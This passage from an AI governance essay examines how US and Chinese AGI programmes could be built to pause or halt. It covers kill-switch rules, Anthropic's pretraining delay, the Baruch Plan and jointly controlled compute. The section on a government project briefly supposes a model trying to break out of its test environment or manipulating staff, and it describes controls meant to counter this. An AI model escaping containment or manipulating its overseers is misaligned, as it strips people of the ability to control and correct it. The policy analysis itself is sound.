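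A dispute over Taiwan could undermine all of these arrangements. China suspended several military talks with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing treats the AI dialogue as part of a relationship that depends on respect for its core interests, so it could suspend that dialogue too. The incident channel might then close during a crisis over Taiwan, when a blackout in America would be most likely to look like the start of a war. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing now to keep the channel open even if other talks are suspended.

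## National and joint programmes designed to be able to stop

A crisis channel helps two governments handle an accident, but it doesn't stop either from racing to build AGI. Some proposals would combine a push for AGI with restraint by including ways to slow or stop the programme. The main designs are a government project with rules for halting, a public programme modelled on Apollo, a leader that uses part of its lead to work on safety, and a project that several countries run together.

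Being able to stop a programme helps only if its leaders would actually do so, and it reassures rivals only if they believe this. It also matters who would control the power the programme created, and whether the secrecy needed to prevent theft would also prevent rivals from seeing that work had stopped.

### A government project with brakes

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) mainly argues that the leaders of such a project should keep the option of giving up the race if they find good evidence that they cannot build AGI safely. She takes no position on whether the US government should take over AGI development.

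Anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run. An engineer who suspected that a model was trying to break out of its test environment would need help from only one person, a designated senior colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the pause to the project's internal monitors within an hour. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's Board and a senior government official a few hours later, and the Board would decide whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord.

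False alarms would waste little time because the first pause is short. If the project had 2,000 technical staff, and each had a 1% chance per year of stopping a run for an hour without good reason, it would lose about 20 hours a year.

The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The data centre would have no outside network connection through which to switch it off, so the order would go through the same designated colleague.

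A stronger safeguard would stop work by default at certain checkpoints, such as before a training run begins or before staff use a new model for research. To continue, developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Congress would give the Board, made up of civilian experts, the legal power to refuse, and approval would require a supermajority. If the Board had five members and approval required four votes, two members could stop the project.

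Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. She therefore expects that the project would probably have to pause, and that following her safety rules would delay AGI. If China kept going during the delay, the project could lose its lead, which is a problem for a government that started it in order to win.

The design includes a separate unit for verification research. If Washington concluded that AGI was too dangerous to build, it would want China to stop too, and the tools for checking whether it had could take years to develop. The unit would start work on them immediately, probably at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. One possible tool is a chip that runs only with a valid licence. The unit would sit outside the core project, so its staff would need less strict security clearance and could work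 with foreign researchers.

### Whether its leaders would use them

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one, but the work went on. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience. By then the project was enormous, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

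Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to prevent this kind of momentum. The officials who tracked China's progress would work separately from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Another team would estimate risks but have no part in deciding what to do about them. Unlike competing companies, a single national project could also set one threshold for stopping without fearing that a less careful American rival would overtake it.

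But the president would probably choose the Board's members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the bodies that oversee nuclear safety, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A president determined to win could nominate the least cautious experts available, and a Congress that agreed could take away the Board's powers.

China would have even more trouble relying on these brakes. Under the plan, if the project paused because of a serious danger, the United States would tell China, ideally show it evidence of the capabilities that caused the alarm, and propose a treaty. But that evidence would also show that the United States had a very powerful model. Chinese officials could not see whether training had stopped, so they might decide to speed up. To convince them, the project would have to let outsiders confirm that its chips were idle, and plan for those visits before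 a crisis.

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power outside her scope, though she wants contingency plans in case people inside the project attempt a coup. The Board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, so it could stop a president from using a model that might escape control, but not from misusing one that reliably obeyed orders.

### An Apollo programme for AGI

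In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue against a secret, centralised project because it would put power in too few hands, make the public suspicious of AI and risk a militarised race with China. They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build power stations and data centres, since China is very good at large construction projects.

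Chessen and Martell prefer a public, civilian programme. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, which would be about $100 billion today. An AGI programme on the Apollo model would pay for safety research, new kinds of AI that companies neglect, shared data and more electricity. It would also help schools and small businesses use AI. They regard AGI as a general-purpose technology, so they expect the country that uses it best to benefit most, even if another country invents it.

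If they are right, a pause would carry fairly little strategic risk, because a few months' delay would not give China control of the world. Yet their programme has no mechanism for stopping. It includes diplomacy to prevent escalation, but it doesn't define a level of danger that would trigger a halt or make anyone responsible for ordering one.

After a fire during an Apollo ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft. It still reached the Moon in 1969. The Soviet Union also suspended crewed flights for 18 months after a cosmonaut died in April 1967. Neither country had promised to wait for the other, so competitors in a race can sometimes stop without an agreement. But both stopped only after deaths that nobody could dispute. The leaders of an AGI programme might have to stop because of a warning that half their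 experts rejected, and after a loss of control they might not get a chance to redesign anything.

Congress could give itself a way to slow or stop a national programme by releasing the funding in stages, each dependent on outside safety tests. Companies could still continue with their own money, so a full halt would also require a law that applied to them.

Openness would make it easier for China to see what the programme was doing and would spread power among more laboratories. But it would also help China catch up, leaving the United States less time to pause. Beijing would notice that Chessen and Martell, like most advocates of a push, still want the United States to lead.

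A public programme can also become hard to share. In September 1963 President Kennedy suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. Within months, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

### Spending a lead on safety

A country or company that is ahead can use some of its lead to be careful. In Gan's model, a leader can slow down a great deal without being overtaken.

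Anthropic offered a practical example on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to make the model better aligned and its weights harder to steal, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

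Anthropic's delay of its run from November to January probably slows AI very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff can keep improving existing models and testing ideas for the next one, so the January run should be better than the November run would have been.

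Anthropic also announced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
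|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | None given |
| Waiting 14 days after each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days |

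The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. But research continues with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days completely inadequate. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

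Amodei estimates that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so losing three days to the delay uses up very little of their lead. But this makes the delay weak evidence of restraint, because a company determined to race could announce the same delay without losing much ground. The benefit depends mostly on how Anthropic uses the time. If it makes its weights much harder to steal, that could protect the American lead for far longer than six weeks.

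Outsiders would also struggle to check the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Independent evaluators now work inside Anthropic and might settle the question for the American public, though not for Beijing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

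There is some evidence that company leaders would stop in an emergency. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Although Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. To reach that conclusion, Anthropic's leaders would have to judge the evidence against their own product.

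Developers might also think that stopping would make things worse. Suppose a company believes AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds AGI first and a 60% chance if a competitor does. It has a reason to continue even if it considers a 20% chance of disaster terrible. But its competitors may believe the same about themselves, in which case nobody stops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's hope that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. He argues that by staying in front, the company also pulls them towards superintelligence.

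Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States could accept without losing its lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. A full pause would be much more convincing than a six-week delay to one training run because the United States would give up much more. But it would quickly lose its lead if the talks dragged on.

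### The Baruch Plan

If no lead is long enough, rivals could try to build AGI together. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal suggested an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any such plant run by a country itself would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess whether it was peaceful. The authority would also spread its plants among different countries, so that no government could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its territory.

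Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy their bombs before agreeing on controls, and it wanted to keep its veto.

Each side had good reason to dislike the order of steps the other proposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither country stopped its weapons work in the meantime. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and Stalin's programme was already under way.

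A joint AGI project would raise the same problem of who goes first, which the United States and China could partly solve by contributing chips at the same rate. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. If each country moved a tenth of its chips into the project every three months, the United States would keep its ten-to-one lead until both ran out, so neither would have to disarm first. But the United States would be contributing ten times as many chips and might expect ten times as many votes. It would also still know its own algorithms, just as it would have known how to make bombs after destroying them.

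Political conditions may be worse today than they were after Hiroshima, when no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do and the Baruch Plan still failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that governments have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. It also describes proposals to base AI institutions on other models, including CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN shows that many countries can share an expensive scientific project, but its discoveries do not let one member dominate the rest.

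### A joint project that a few members could halt

A joint project need not include every rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments. This could reduce racing among allies, but the Chinese government might see it as a larger American push for AGI.

A more recent proposal would include rivals and give each of them a way to stop the project. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few remote sites and develop AI there under constant monitoring. The proposal is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and West German coal and steel under a common authority after the Second World War. At first, the body could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against it. Later, its members would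 get shares of the computing power for approved uses.

If members holding about 30% of the votes wanted a halt, they could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a country with the means could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities. This extends the logic of MAIM, but the members would be threatening a project they partly controlled and could see inside.

A low threshold for halting makes it much more likely that the project would stop in time. Suppose each of ten members has one vote and a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If any three can order a halt, there is about a 99% chance that they will. If six have to agree, the chance is only 63%. A low threshold also leads to some unnecessary halts. If each member has a 10% chance each year of wanting a halt for selfish reasons, there is about a 7% chance that at least three will want one in the same year. If any single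 member could stop the project, the chance of an unnecessary halt would be 65%. These figures assume that members decide independently, whereas real governments would follow their allies or give in to pressure.

This design does the most to solve the problem of trust, because China could help to stop the project and would not have to rely on an American promise to stop it. The project's own managers would also have less chance to ignore a warning.

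The sites would be much harder to control. A country that seized a data centre on its territory might get the most advanced AI in the world before the others could switch the centre off. The body's own leaders could also try to take power, which is the main reason for letting countries bomb its sites. Spreading the sites, as Acheson and Lilienthal proposed for atomic plants, would help less than it would have with uranium, because a thief could copy the weights from one site and run them elsewhere. Staff from many countries would need access to the project, which would give spies more opportunities.

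The coal and steel precedent is also weaker than it looks. By 1951 France and West Germany were both under American protection and feared the Soviet Union more than each other. The United States and China have no shared protector, and Trump has ruled out working with China on AI while the United States is ahead.

### Sharing benefits and sharing control

Rivals could share the benefits of AGI without building it together. In the earlier example based on the model by Abraham and colleagues, first place was worth 10 and second place 2, and a country gained 2 on average by racing while the other held back. If both countries promise to share enough that first place is worth 8 and second place 4, the gain falls to 1. A country that expects racing to cause harm of 1.25 would then prefer to hold back if the other does too. But if it expects the promise to hold only half the time, the gain is 1.5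 and racing is again the better choice.

A country that leads in AI can easily withdraw benefits such as cheap access to AI services. Giving up control is harder to reverse, but it can also be dangerous. If the United States sent China chips or model weights as a guarantee, China could use them to build more powerful AI of its own.

Giving a rival the right to halt the leading project would not help it build anything, so this may be the easiest form of control for a leader to share. The rival could still use the right for blackmail, by threatening to stop the project during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. A time limit would reduce this danger. For example, a single country could be allowed to stop the project for a week, but a longer halt would need support from others.

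### Keeping an agreement possible

None of these designs is close to ready, and the US government may not want to choose one yet. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress published 23 recommendations for preparing for a slowdown without starting one. It fears that an unprepared government would respond to a disaster with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

IFP proposes "if-then" pacing. The government would work out in advance which kinds of automated research were likely to be dangerous. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. One of IFP's example thresholds is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. AI could still advance faster than it does today, so this is a milder restraint than a Board that has to approve each step.

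Publishing the thresholds would make the promise easier to believe, because Beijing could see whether Washington acted when a company crossed one. Beijing would find it harder to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold that depended on secret test results.

IFP also recommends using the official AI dialogue with China to develop common guidelines for managing automated research and to discuss which verification tools each side would accept. It notes that American and Chinese companies signed the same safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Other countries with national AI institutes would also work on verification, partly because American and Chinese companies use data centres abroad.

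IFP also wants tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, which it thinks could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case. Beijing might then suspect that talk of cooperation was a way to keep China behind. IFP acknowledges that foreign governments may likewise trust verification research less if the US government helps to develop it. It would accept that risk for the sake of speed, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse suggests bringing in other countries.

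Secrecy and verification also conflict inside the data centre. IFP recommends a highly secure cluster for the most sensitive models, which would cost an estimated $277 million to $345 million at full size, and a separate cluster where researchers could demonstrate verification. The two are separate because some verification equipment gives attackers new ways in. An actual AGI programme could not separate them so easily, because rivals would most want to check the computers that held its most valuable secrets. If its leaders might one day have to prove that they had stopped, they would need to install the verification equipment from the start and accept somewhat weaker security.
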